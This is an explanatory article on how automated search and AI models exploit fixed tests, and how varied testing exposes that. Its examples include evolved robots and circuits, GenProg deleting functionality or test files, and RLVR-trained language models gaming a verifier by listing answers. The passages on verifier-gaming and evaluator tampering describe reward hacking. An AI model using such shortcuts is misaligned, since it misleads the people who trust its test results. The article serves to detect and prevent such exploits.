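# Testing Candidate Solutions Under Varied Conditions to Prevent Exploits

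## Why a fixed test gets exploited

Engineers and researchers often use an automatic *search* to design things. The search proposes *candidates*, which are possible solutions such as programs, robot bodies or trained policies. An automatic *evaluator* runs each candidate and returns a score, and the search keeps the candidates that score well as the starting point for the next round. Evolutionary algorithms do this by copying and mutating the best designs so far. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller by trial and error towards higher reward, and an AI coding agent does something similar when it rewrites a program until the tests pass.

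A fixed test can be exploited because its score is a proxy, a number chosen because it usually rises when the desired result occurs. Candidates regularly raise the score without doing the job, and a way of doing this is called an *exploit*. One defence is varied testing, in which the evaluator turns the test around, changes its conditions, or keeps some tests back for later. A candidate that does the job should still score well. An exploit should stop working, but how likely this is depends on why it works.

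### Falling creatures and an empty list

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand stories, selected from 90 submissions, by researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. The stories are good evidence that exploits happen, but the selection makes them an unreliable guide to how often.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a physics simulation. He wanted them to move on land, so he scored each creature by its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. The early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling turned their height into speed, and some somersaulted at the end to keep that speed up. Sims removed the exploit by letting each body settle before the measurement began.

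A rough calculation shows why height raises the score so much. When a stiff pole of height h topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves h/2 sideways. Over a trial of T seconds, its average speed is h/(2T), so a ten-metre pole would average half a metre per second in a ten-second trial without moving a joint.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and it scores each changed program by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained exactly the numbers that went in, which a correct sort also requires.

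### How selection gets there

In the sorting case, the search begins with copies of the faulty program, each carrying a small random edit. The evaluator runs every copy on the tests and counts the passes. Copies with more passes leave more offspring, which carry further edits, and the loop repeats. The search receives only the count. A copy that sorts properly and a copy that returns nothing get the same count, so the search treats them alike, and the outcome depends on which turns up first.

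The exploit is usually easier to find. Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the intended result, and both cases support this. Making a program return nothing can take a single edit, while a real repair may need the right change in the right place. Walking needs limbs and a controller that coordinates them, and having only half of this may not improve the score at all. Growing taller raises the score from the first centimetre, so selection can increase height gradually.

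Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured this for program repair. They examined the patches (proposed code changes) available to two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real bugs in eight open-source projects. For 45 of the bugs, none of the available patches was correct, and most of the rest had only one correct patch. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. If a search tries patches in random order and stops at the first one that passes, and there are r wrong passing patches for each correct one, its chance of stopping at a correct patch is 1/(1 + r), or about one in three hundred when r = 300.

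Better tests make a passing patch more likely to be correct. The exception in Long and Rinard's data was PHP, which had ten times as many tests as any other project, and where wrong passing patches typically outnumbered correct ones only by tens. A search that also uses information from outside the tests is more likely to find a correct patch than one guided by the test score alone. SPR ranks patches with hand-written rules, and Prophet ranks them with patterns learned from human patches. Of the 19 bugs for which their basic search space held a correct patch, SPR's first passing patch was correct for 11 and Prophet's for 15.

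GenProg was close to being such a search. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked GenProg's published patches for 105 bugs and found correct patches for only two. Of the 110 patches that passed the tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. They also point out that most of these bugs came with a single failing test. The faulty program already passed every other test, so the score gave no credit for getting closer to a repair.

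*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's creators, describes a web server on which GenProg's repairs could close a security hole by disabling a little-used feature. Across 12,000 recorded PHP requests, the share of responses that changed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For an operator under attack at night, that may be the right repair. This is a fair but partial answer to the charge that such repairs are exploits, and it means that nobody can call a candidate an exploit without first saying what the evaluator's builder wanted.

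The same pattern also appears in newer systems. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 further cases, many from modern machine learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that AI agents exploited coding and data tasks more often when the tasks became harder to solve legitimately and the shortcuts stayed the same.

### Four things behind one high score

A candidate can score near the top and then fail in use for at least four reasons, which need different remedies. We can't tell from the score alone which reason applies.

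The candidate may be a genuine but incomplete solution. A sorting program that mishandles only repeated numbers will pass any test whose lists contain no repeats. Yu (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, calls the equivalent in program repair "incomplete fixing" and distinguishes it from patches that break working behavior.

A solution may also fit an accidental feature of the tests. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who wanted neural networks that could learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by reversing whatever had just happened. The flaw was in the order of the items, not in the scoring rule,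 which rewarded eating food and avoiding poison as the researchers intended.

In the empty-list example, the flaw is in the evaluator. Its rule for "sorted" accepts something that is not a sort, just as Sims's rule for speed rewarded a fall. The simulated world around the candidate can also be flawed. Sims's simulator at first calculated motion in short time steps with a simple approximation, which worked well for ordinary movement but built up errors when things moved fast. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts quickly enough for those errors to propel them through the water. Dharna and colleagues likewise distinguish a flawed reward from an environment that fails to enforce its intended constraints.

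Tampering is a different kind of exploit, because the candidate changes the evaluator or its files. In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with target output stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and the evaluator, with nothing left to compare against, gave perfect scores to that candidate and its peers. The empty-list program didn't change the evaluator or its files, so it would have earned the same score on a clean machine.

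All of these except the incomplete solution count as exploits. The word doesn't imply a bad motive, and a mutated program has none. NIST, the US standards agency, took the same position on AI evaluations in 2025, saying that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent.

### Where variation helps, and where it cannot

Varying the test conditions works best against exploits that rely on accidental features of the test. The experimenters solved the problem by shuffling the order of food and poison, so that reversing the last outcome no longer worked.

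Adding new tests can also expose incomplete solutions, provided somebody knows the right answers. Yu added automatically generated tests to a repair system and found that they helped against patches that broke working behaviour but did very little about incomplete fixes. A computer can easily generate new inputs, but it is harder to know the correct output for each, particularly where the existing program is wrong. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

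Varying the test conditions protects against a flaw in the evaluator only if the flaw can be exploited under some conditions and not others. (A *condition* is anything about a test that can differ between runs, such as the input, the starting pose or the amount of noise.) Ten thousand new lists would not catch the empty-list program, because it passes the ordering check on all of them. It is an *invariant exploit*, one that works equally well under every condition the evaluator varies. Weimer (2013) notes in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that more tests produced a better repair of the sorting program. Those tests must have checked something besides order, since any test of order alone accepts an empty list. Weimer, who co-created GenProg, suggests asking whether an empty program could pass each test.

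Qi and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. Some of GenProg's tests checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error, not whether its output was correct. For 37 of the 55 bugs that GenProg had reportedly repaired, none of the patches gave correct output even on the inputs already in the test suite. Checking the output on those inputs would have exposed the faulty patches without any new inputs.

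Some changes to the test would expose the exploit in Sims's creatures, and others would not. Turning the starting position by ninety degrees doesn't affect a pole that moves by falling over, since it falls equally far in any direction. Doubling the length of the trial halves the pole's average speed but doesn't change a steady walker's.

Varying the test conditions does not prevent tampering. A candidate that can delete one target file can delete the target files for every scenario, so extra scenarios only add more perfect scores. The remedy is to isolate the evaluator. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a system that does this for coding tests. The candidate's code runs in one environment, and a separate trusted grader, which alone holds the expected answers, sends in the inputs and judges the outputs. Code that takes over its whole environment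 still cannot forge a pass, because the answers never enter that environment. When the researchers had AI agents attack the system, no attempt succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself. About a quarter of the completed attempts still passed, mostly because the original tasks had weak tests, which isolation does not fix.

### Three forms of variation and two uses for them

Varied testing takes three forms. An evaluator can present the same test in several *orientations*, which differ only in ways that should not affect a correct candidate's score, such as the order of a list to be sorted or the direction a creature faces on flat ground. An evaluator can also change the conditions in ways that may legitimately affect the score, such as roughening the ground or lengthening the trial. Finally, the experimenter can withhold whole *scenarios*, which are complete tests with every condition fixed,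 from the search. These are called *held-out tests*, while *visible tests* are those whose content or scores the search can use as it runs.

Varied tests can shape the search or check its results. In the food experiment, shuffling shaped the search because the varied tests counted towards the score, and selection began to favour different networks. Repair researchers more often use varied tests to check results afterwards. Le Goues and colleagues list held-out tests, generated tests and fuzzing (running a program on masses of random input) as ways to judge a finished patch, usually alongside a manual comparison with the developer's own fix. Different orientations and changed conditions can be used for either purpose, but held-out scenarios can only be used for checking, because a scenario whose score guides the search is no longer held out.

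Using varied tests to shape the search raises the harder question of whether they remove exploits or replace them with others. When an exploit no longer scores well, the search may turn to real solutions, or it may settle on a different exploit that depends on something the tests still hold fixed. Twenty-second trials halve the toppling pole's score, but doubling the pole's height restores it. Creatures bred for jumping found a second loophole after the experimenter closed the first.

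Adding tests that rule out bad solutions sometimes leads a search to a good one and sometimes leaves it with none. Weimer reports that GenProg first "fixed" a small web server by removing its ability to handle POST requests, which send data to the server, and that adding a sixth test to the original five produced a high-quality repair. But when Qi and colleagues reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, using corrected scripts and new tests that exposed each bad patch, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg's search space contained few correct patches. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's.

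## Deciding which conditions to vary

The builder of an evaluator has to work out in advance what a high score could depend on. One simple way is to list everything that could affect the score, mark what a correct solution is allowed to rely on, and vary the rest.

One way to make the list is to follow a single evaluation from start to finish. The candidate starts in some state, receives inputs in some order, and runs for some length of time on some machine or simulator. An instrument or formula then turns its behaviour into a number. Each stage has settings, including ones the builder never consciously chose, such as a simulator's default temperature or files left over from the previous candidate. Which items to mark depends on where the winner will be used. A sorting program may rely on its computer to compare numbers correctly, but it shouldn't rely on every list having ten items unless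 every list it will sort has ten.

In the food-and-poison experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, the list would include the objects' appearance, the reward or penalty for eating them, and the order in which they came. A network needs the appearance and the feedback to learn, but not the order. Lehman and colleagues report that food and poison alternated until the experimenters shuffled them.

The method of randomising also matters. Suppose a test contains five food items and five poisonous ones in shuffled order. A network that always guesses the opposite of the last item will be right 5/9 of the time, or 56%, because each item shown leaves fewer of its own kind to come. With n items of each kind, the figure is n/(2n − 1). Flipping a coin to choose each item reduces it to one half. The difference of six percentage points matters because a search works by building on small advantages.

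### Jakobi's envelope of noise

Nick Jakobi gave the clearest statement of this procedure in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997). He was evolving robot controllers at the University of Sussex. Testing every candidate on a real robot is slow (an earlier experiment by other researchers needed 65 hours for 100 generations), so he wanted to test them in simulation. But every simulation leaves some things out and gets the rest slightly wrong, and a controller that depends on those errors will fail on the real robot.

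Jakobi starts by choosing a *base set* of interactions between the robot and its surroundings for the simulator to model. These must be enough to make the desired behaviour possible, and might include how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. To run, the simulator also needs values for everything outside the base set, which the builder has to make up. Jakobi calls these made-up parts *implementation aspects*. A controller can come to depend on them as easily as on the base set, though they correspond to nothing in the real world.

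A single simulated sensor reading can have both base set and implementation aspects. Suppose the builder knows only that a sensor pointed in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13. The simulator has to return a particular value, and it might return 7 every time. The range belongs to the base set, but the constant 7 is an implementation aspect, and a controller tuned to it may not work on the robot.

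Jakobi then varies each implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so widely that a controller can score well in all its trials only by ignoring it. He also varies the base set, but only slightly, so that the controller has to tolerate errors in the model. Since each controller's score is an average over several trials, depending on something unreliable lowers it. Suppose one controller scores 100 when a simulator feature has a convenient value and 20 when it doesn't, while another ignores the feature and always scores 80. The first has the higher average only if the convenient value turns up in more than three-quarters of the trials.

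Jakobi warns against simply adding a lot of noise to everything outside the base set, because controllers can come to depend on noise that is present in every trial. In a 1995 experiment, he and two colleagues gave a simulated robot more noise than the real one had, and the search found controllers that relied on the extra noise. They scored reliably in simulation but "failed miserably" on the robot. The amount and kind of noise therefore have to change between trials, and ideally the different versions of an implementation aspect should have nothing in common. Jakobi concedes that this is hard to guarantee, but argues that it is enough if the search can find controllers that ignore the aspect much more easily than controllers that rely on whatever the versions still share.

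The hypothesis is that controllers which score reliably under these rules will work on the real robot, however crude the simulator. But a less accurate simulator needs more variation to cover its errors, and with too much variation the search finds no reliable controller at all. Jakobi suggests setting the range of variation from the builder's estimate of how inaccurate the simulator is. Researchers who randomise training environments for reinforcement learning use much the same idea.

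### Two robots

Jakobi first tried this on a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction, when the light was already behind it. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and did not model the junction. Instead, when the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program rotated it ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of a second one.

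To the robot's short-range sensors, this is nearly the same as a T-junction, except that a solid wall stands behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi treated readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, making them as high as possible in some trials, low in others and random in others. He also varied the corridor's length and width (13 to 23 cm), the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit stretch.

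Evolving a good controller in simulation took about four hours of computing, while doing it on a robot would have taken more than 17 months of continuous testing. Jakobi ran one controller 60 times on the real Khepera, and it turned the right way every time. A third of those runs used a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

The other robot carried a camera and had to drive towards a white triangle rather than a white square on a black wall. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for this task on the real machine in about 36 hours. Those controllers worked roughly 80% of the time under the right lighting and failed if somebody opened the blinds. They failed completely when the laboratory later hung lamps that flashed at different rates. Jakobi's list for the same task shows how the procedure works in practice.

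| What the score could depend on | May a correct controller rely on it? | What Jakobi did |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes being brighter than walls | Yes | Kept shapes at 14–15 on the camera's scale and walls at 0–13 |
| Exact brightness within those ranges | No | Chose one of three patterns for each trial: changing over time, changing as the robot turned, or constant |
| Brightness of the floor and ceiling | No | Let it take any value from 0 to 15 |
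| The side the triangle is on | No | Put it on the left in half the trials |
| Exact camera angle | Only roughly | Tilted the view by 1 to 8 degrees and turned it by up to 3 |
| Response to motor commands | Only roughly | Changed the robot's momentum and added small errors to its wheel speeds |

Under the disco lights, the evolved controller reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened when Jakobi's body briefly blocked the lights. In three others, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time.

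These are strong results for two particular controllers, since each set of trials tested a single evolved network. They are weaker evidence about how much the variation contributed to the success, because Jakobi did not evolve controllers in the same simulators without the variation, and for the camera robot he also changed the type of network. He had to change it because the type used in the earlier work repeatedly failed to produce a reliable controller, apparently because it couldn't handle so much uncertainty. Widening the range of test conditions is likely to cause similar failures, so it may require a more capable kind of candidate as well as more computing time.

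### A circuit that depended on its chip

Jakobi's approach also rules out solutions that rely on real effects the builder didn't think of. Adrian Thompson, another Sussex researcher, wanted those solutions. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), he evolved a circuit on a physical reconfigurable chip, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at five volts for one and zero volts for the other. It had 100 cells and no clock, and each cell responded within a few billionths of a second, far too fast for a single cell to time either tone.

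Thompson did vary some conditions. For each evaluation, he played five bursts of each tone in a new random order, after resetting the chip so that nothing carried over from the previous candidate. He also had to correct for the measuring instrument, which responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Without the correction, useless circuits that copied their input to their output received some credit, and the search got stuck on them. He used the same corner of the same chip throughout. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

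Thompson then varied the conditions he had left alone during the search. The temperature had already drifted across a range of about 10 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range, but its output began to flicker when he heated it with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Moving the design to a different part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another circuit in the final population was within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations there restored perfect performance. But when he moved the new population back to the original position, its best circuit lost performance again, because the search had adapted it to the new position without making it independent of position.

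Whether this is a defect depends on the intended use. A correct solution may rely on a chip's quirks if the device will stay on that chip in one room, but not if a factory will load the design onto thousands of chips. For the second case, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips would run in parallel, so each evaluation would take no longer than before.

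Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that Thompson listed the conditions that affected the original circuit: temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output, and position on the chip. He then evolved the old population further on five chips kept at the limits of these conditions. A degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

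The tests required a set of chips, equipment to control their surroundings, and more evolution beyond the original weeks. Even so, they covered few of the possible combinations. If each of the seven conditions had only two extremes, there would be 2⁷ = 128 ways to combine them, and five chips can cover five at a time. Gordon and Bentley note that nothing guaranteed correct behaviour everywhere between the limits, although the results suggest that the search generalised better than one would expect from so small a sample.

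Testers can also vary whether candidates run in simulation or on hardware. Gordon and Bentley describe work by Stoica and colleagues, who had the reverse of Jakobi's problem because their circuits worked on the physical chip but often failed in simulation. They began scoring some of each generation's circuits on hardware and the rest in software, so that a design that worked in only one could not keep succeeding.

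### Rockets tested in the wrong wind

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Evolving Model Rockets*, Schrum and Crosby (2025) varied the wind, which turned out to matter less than the conditions they held fixed. They evolved the nose cone, body length and fins of small rockets for an introductory engineering course, using the OpenRocket simulator. Each design flew three simulated flights, with average winds of about 2, 3.6 and 5.1 metres per second and increasingly strong gusts. Its score was 40 minus the standard deviation of the three peak altitudes in metres, so a rocket that reached the same height in all three flights scored 40. Designs with too little aerodynamic stability scored zero.

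In early runs the search favoured long, thin fins, which keep a rocket stable while adding little weight. These fins snap easily when cut from balsa wood, but the simulated fins never broke. Schrum and Crosby added a rule against very thin fins, but later runs still produced fins that barely touched the body and nose cones too long to be practical. They removed most of these designs by hand before choosing 12 rockets to build.

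They launched each rocket once. Three spun out of control, and only five came within ten metres of their simulated altitude. The altitude figures are rough, because the onboard altimeters failed and an observer had to measure the angle to each rocket from the ground. The crashes are better evidence of what had gone wrong. The hooks that held the motors in place were stiffer than expected, so the motors sat further back than in the simulation, which made every rocket less stable. Two of the three that crashed had been only just stable enough in the simulation, and the third probably lost a fin at launch.

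Varying the wind did little to guide the search. Most of the designs the search kept already scored close to 40, which means they flew about equally well in all three winds. A condition that hardly changes any candidate's score can't separate good candidates from bad ones. A builder can check for this before starting the search by scoring a handful of designs at both ends of each condition's range, though a later exploit may respond to a condition differently than those designs do.

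Schrum and Crosby concluded that imperfect construction had probably contributed most to the failures. When they rebuilt the three failed rockets more carefully, two flew successfully, which supports this conclusion. They suggest scoring each design on how consistently it flies when its own measurements change slightly, instead of when the wind changes.

Small changes to the measurements would have exposed designs that only just met the stability limit. They would do less to expose weak fins, because a simulator in which nothing breaks gives a fragile fin the same score as a sturdy one, whatever the wind or motor position. Someone would have to add breakage to the model before varying fin strength. Evolved solar structures likewise exploited a flaw in their simulator even though the evaluator tested them at many sun angles.

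### Finding the conditions nobody listed

A condition left off the list stays fixed, so a candidate can depend on it in every test. Jakobi considers the hardest part of his method to be identifying the implementation aspects, since most of them are by-products of how the simulator was written.

Real hardware has the same problem. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a search meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), one winning circuit generated no signal and had instead become a radio, which picked up the hum of a nearby computer and passed it to the measuring instrument. The circuit might well have passed tests at other temperatures and voltages as long as the computer stayed where it was. Switching the computer off would have exposed the exploit, but only someone who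 already suspected the computer would have thought to do that.

The most direct way to find such a gap is to look at how the winners work. A winner that seems too simple for its task, like the sparsely connected networks in the food experiment, is especially worth examining. Simplicity alone doesn't prove that a solution is an exploit, though. Thompson's circuit used only 32 of its 100 cells, and it did distinguish the tones. In the rocket project, the thin fins were easy to see in the early designs, and noticing them led to the new rule.

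A more systematic approach is to remove or change parts of the test and score the candidate again. If its score holds up without information that any correct solution needs, the candidate is getting its answers some other way. Hiding the objects from the food networks would have revealed this. If the score falls after a change that should make no difference, the candidate depends on something missing from the list of conditions to vary.

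Thompson did this to his circuit with a short program. It picked a cell at random, froze the cell's output at 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's performance. If performance dropped, the program restored the cell. Otherwise it left the cell frozen and picked another. Most of the circuit was unnecessary. But several cells mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output, and freezing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Neither would appear on a list drawn up from the circuit diagram, and both could differ from one chip to the next.

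The procedure needs more careful measurement than the search. Thompson used longer tests than he had during evolution, but they still missed some effects. Freezing any one of the cells in the top-left corner made too small a difference to detect, but freezing all of them did obvious damage. He had to settle those cases by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Removing inputs in groups as well as one by one is therefore worthwhile.

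Experts can suggest conditions that are not apparent from the code or the winners. An electronics engineer knows that chips vary between batches and that manufacturers guarantee them only within certain temperature and voltage limits, which gives both conditions to vary and ranges to test. It is also worth asking experts about simulator defaults. Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza and colleagues evolved many circuits they could not build, using a simulator that was set to 27 °C and allowed unrealistically high currents. Tech Briefs describes a NASA simulation in which a logic gate evolved at 27 °C worked progressively worse as the temperature rose to 180 °C. The people who build and operate the finished product are worth asking too, since anyone who had tried to fit a motor into one of the model rockets would have known about the stiff hooks.

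When a known condition is impractical to vary, the builder can forbid candidates from relying on it. Gordon and Bentley describe researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory who evolved digital circuits in simulation and wanted them to work on any chip of the intended type. They banned feedback, meaning connections that lead a signal back to an earlier point in the circuit, so that no design could depend on the simulator's exact timing. Timing differences on a real chip could then delay the correct answer but not change it. The ban also excludes every good design that needs feedback, and it would have ruled out Thompson's tone detector, which contained many feedback connections.

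## Testing each candidate in several orientations and combining the scores

Some conditions on the builder's list only change a test's orientation, so they should not affect a correct candidate's score. An evaluator can change one of these conditions, score the candidate again and check whether the two scores match, without knowing what the right score is.

Let x be a scenario and s(x) a candidate's score on it. The builder chooses k transformations, g₁ to gₖ, usually including one that leaves x unchanged. Each gᵢ turns x into an equivalent scenario, written gᵢ·x, and the evaluator computes the scores s(g₁·x) to s(gₖ·x). A correct candidate's scores should agree, apart from the variation between repeated runs of the same scenario. A larger difference suggests that the candidate depends on something it should ignore. Agreement is weaker evidence, since it only rules out dependence on the changes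 the builder tried.

### Turning designs and robots

Many simulators divide space into square cells, so a design's score can depend on its angle to the grid. Suppose an evaluator measures the length of a design's edge by adding up the sides of the cells along it. An edge ten units long that runs parallel to the grid measures 10. The same edge laid diagonally becomes a staircase and measures 10√2, or about 14.1. If long edges score well, perhaps because they shed heat, the search can increase the measured length by 41% just by tilting the design.

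A quarter turn would not expose this, because it maps a square grid onto itself and turns one diagonal edge into another. An eighth of a turn brings the measured length back to 10. The builder therefore has to choose turns that are not symmetries of the simulator's structure. Changing the cell size also works. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (Tang, 2026) reports that 87% of one apparent gain disappeared on a grid with cells half as wide.

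When a robot and its target are rotated together on flat ground, a correct controller should score the same. If only the robot is rotated, it may have to turn before walking to the target, which leaves it less time to walk. A small drop in score is then legitimate, and the builder has to decide how large a drop to tolerate.

The losses can be far larger than that. In *Lexicase Selection for Multi-task Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton and Moore evolved simulated four-legged robots to climb over a wall and reach a target straight ahead. They then removed the wall and tested the robots with the target at 100 positions along a half-circle. Many of the robots still reached targets near the middle, but their performance got worse towards both sides. When they included the 100 positions in the search, the evolved robots turned almost perfectly, with a few exceptions. These robots climbed somewhat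 worse after the same number of generations, but after twice as many there was no significant difference.

Robot arms controlled by AI models have shown the same weakness. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that work from camera images and a written instruction. One, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1% of attempts on the standard benchmark but in 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a fall from 96.75% to 60.77% for a newer model. The weakness can largely be fixed, since the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 96.2% with changed starting poses.

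### Metamorphic testing

Software testers call this kind of check *metamorphic testing*. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule that connects a correct program's outputs on related inputs. *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (Saha, 2020) explains that this helps with the oracle problem because it is usually easier to predict how two outputs should be related than to predict either of them. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) lists applications including compilers, encryption programs and self-driving systems.

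Shuffling a list before sorting it, for example, should leave the result unchanged, and a program that sorts only the first half of its input will usually break this relation. GenProg's empty-list program satisfies it, because it returns the same empty list for every shuffle. But that program breaks the relation that adding a number to the input should make the output one item longer.

An evaluator needs relations of this second sort, where the output has to change in a known way, because a candidate that ignores its input looks perfectly stable. Fei and colleagues found that models controlling robot arms largely ignored their instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered success less than almost any other change, which alone could have suggested that the models understood language well. But deleting the instructions barely changed OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks. When the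 instructions named a different object to fetch, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to go for the original object.

### Renaming the trains

Language models that write rules or programs can also tailor their answers to the evaluator, and a logically equivalent version of the task can expose this. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier checks each answer and rewards the correct ones.

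Their puzzles describe a set of trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car", and write it in a logic language. Many different rules can be correct, so the ordinary verifier only checks that the submitted rule gives each listed train the right label. A model can pass this check without finding any rule by naming the eastbound trains one by one, starting with "train0 is eastbound".

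Helff and colleagues caught this by renaming every train and car, leaving the colours and other properties unchanged, and running the verifier again on the model's original answer. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. The check doesn't require a second answer from the model or knowledge of the intended rule. It also catches disguised lists, such as GPT-5's rule that a train is eastbound if it has any of several named cars.

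Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The ordinary verifier would have counted both shortcuts and genuine solutions as successes, and the figures for the hardest level show how misleading the resulting success rate can be.

| Model | Genuine solutions | Shortcuts, out of 250 | Ordinary verifier's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | about 50% |
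| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | about 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | about 77% |

The ordinary verifier would have reversed the correct ranking of these three models. Across all levels, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, from none at low effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because none of the models trained without it took any. The comparison between models is only weak evidence for this, because GPT-5 nano alone produced almost three-quarters of the shortcuts, two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR produced none, and outsiders can only presume how OpenAI trained its models.

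Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one through the ordinary verifier and the other through the renamed puzzles. The two verifiers' scores separated at around step 250 in the first copy and ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10, but they stayed together throughout in the second. The renamed puzzles therefore detected the exploit in the first copy and, when used for the reward, kept it from developing in the second. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of puzzle.

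Renaming exposes only answers that use the names. A model could describe each eastbound train by the full list of its cars' colours and lengths, and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass under any renaming but fail on a train outside the original set.

A test can also target the solver instead of a finished answer. *ALBI* (2026), which combines a language model with a program that searches for logical rules, renames the predicates (the words for properties and relations, such as "has car") and requires the system to find a correct rule just as well as before. This requires a new run for every version, but it can show whether the solver relied on familiar words.

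Similar tests can reveal memorised answers. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes researchers who rewrote the faulty programs in two bug-repair benchmarks without changing their behaviour. Language models repaired fewer of the rewritten programs, and the drops correlated with signs that a model had memorised the original code.

### Making sure the versions are equivalent

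This approach assumes that the changed test is equivalent to the original, which is easy to get wrong when the test is written in ordinary language. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) tests models on logic questions in deliberately convoluted wording, with two human annotators checking that each version means the same as the original. In one example, "Humans are mammals" becomes a denial of the statement that if something exists that is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal.

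These are not quite equivalent. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second is false, so the convoluted version also asserts that something exists that is not an animal. The slip probably affects few questions, but a model that accounts for it could justifiably give a different answer.

A checklist makes such slips less likely. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), a language model that did not help write the changed tasks reviews each one. It checks, among other things, that only the intended part of the task changed and that the correct answer is unchanged and can still be reached. A task must pass every check to stay in the benchmark.

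The evaluator can also cause the disagreement. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found a 41-point difference in reliability between widely used programs that check mathematical answers, mostly because of how they handled spaces and line breaks. An extra space could therefore make a correct answer fail.

The builder can test for this by giving the evaluator known good and bad answers in several forms. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) did this for tasks whose answers are numbers or three-dimensional shapes. The shape checker had to accept a correct shape after the experimenters moved it or listed its facets in a different order, and reject it after they dented it, removed facets or rescaled it by 2% or more. After calibration, the evaluators accepted all 7,065 valid answers and rejected all 28,808 invalid ones. This is reassuring about the kinds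 of damage the experimenters thought of, but a search may find others.

### Four candidates and five rules

The evaluator has to turn the scores from each orientation into a decision. Suppose four candidates each run in four orientations. A is honest and scores 0.70 every time. B and C are exploits that depend on orientation, with B working in one and C in three. D is an invariant exploit and scores 1.0 in all four.

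| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by orientation | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| First orientation only | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Lower quartile (interpolated) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.775 | 1.00 |
| Pass-all, threshold 0.6 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
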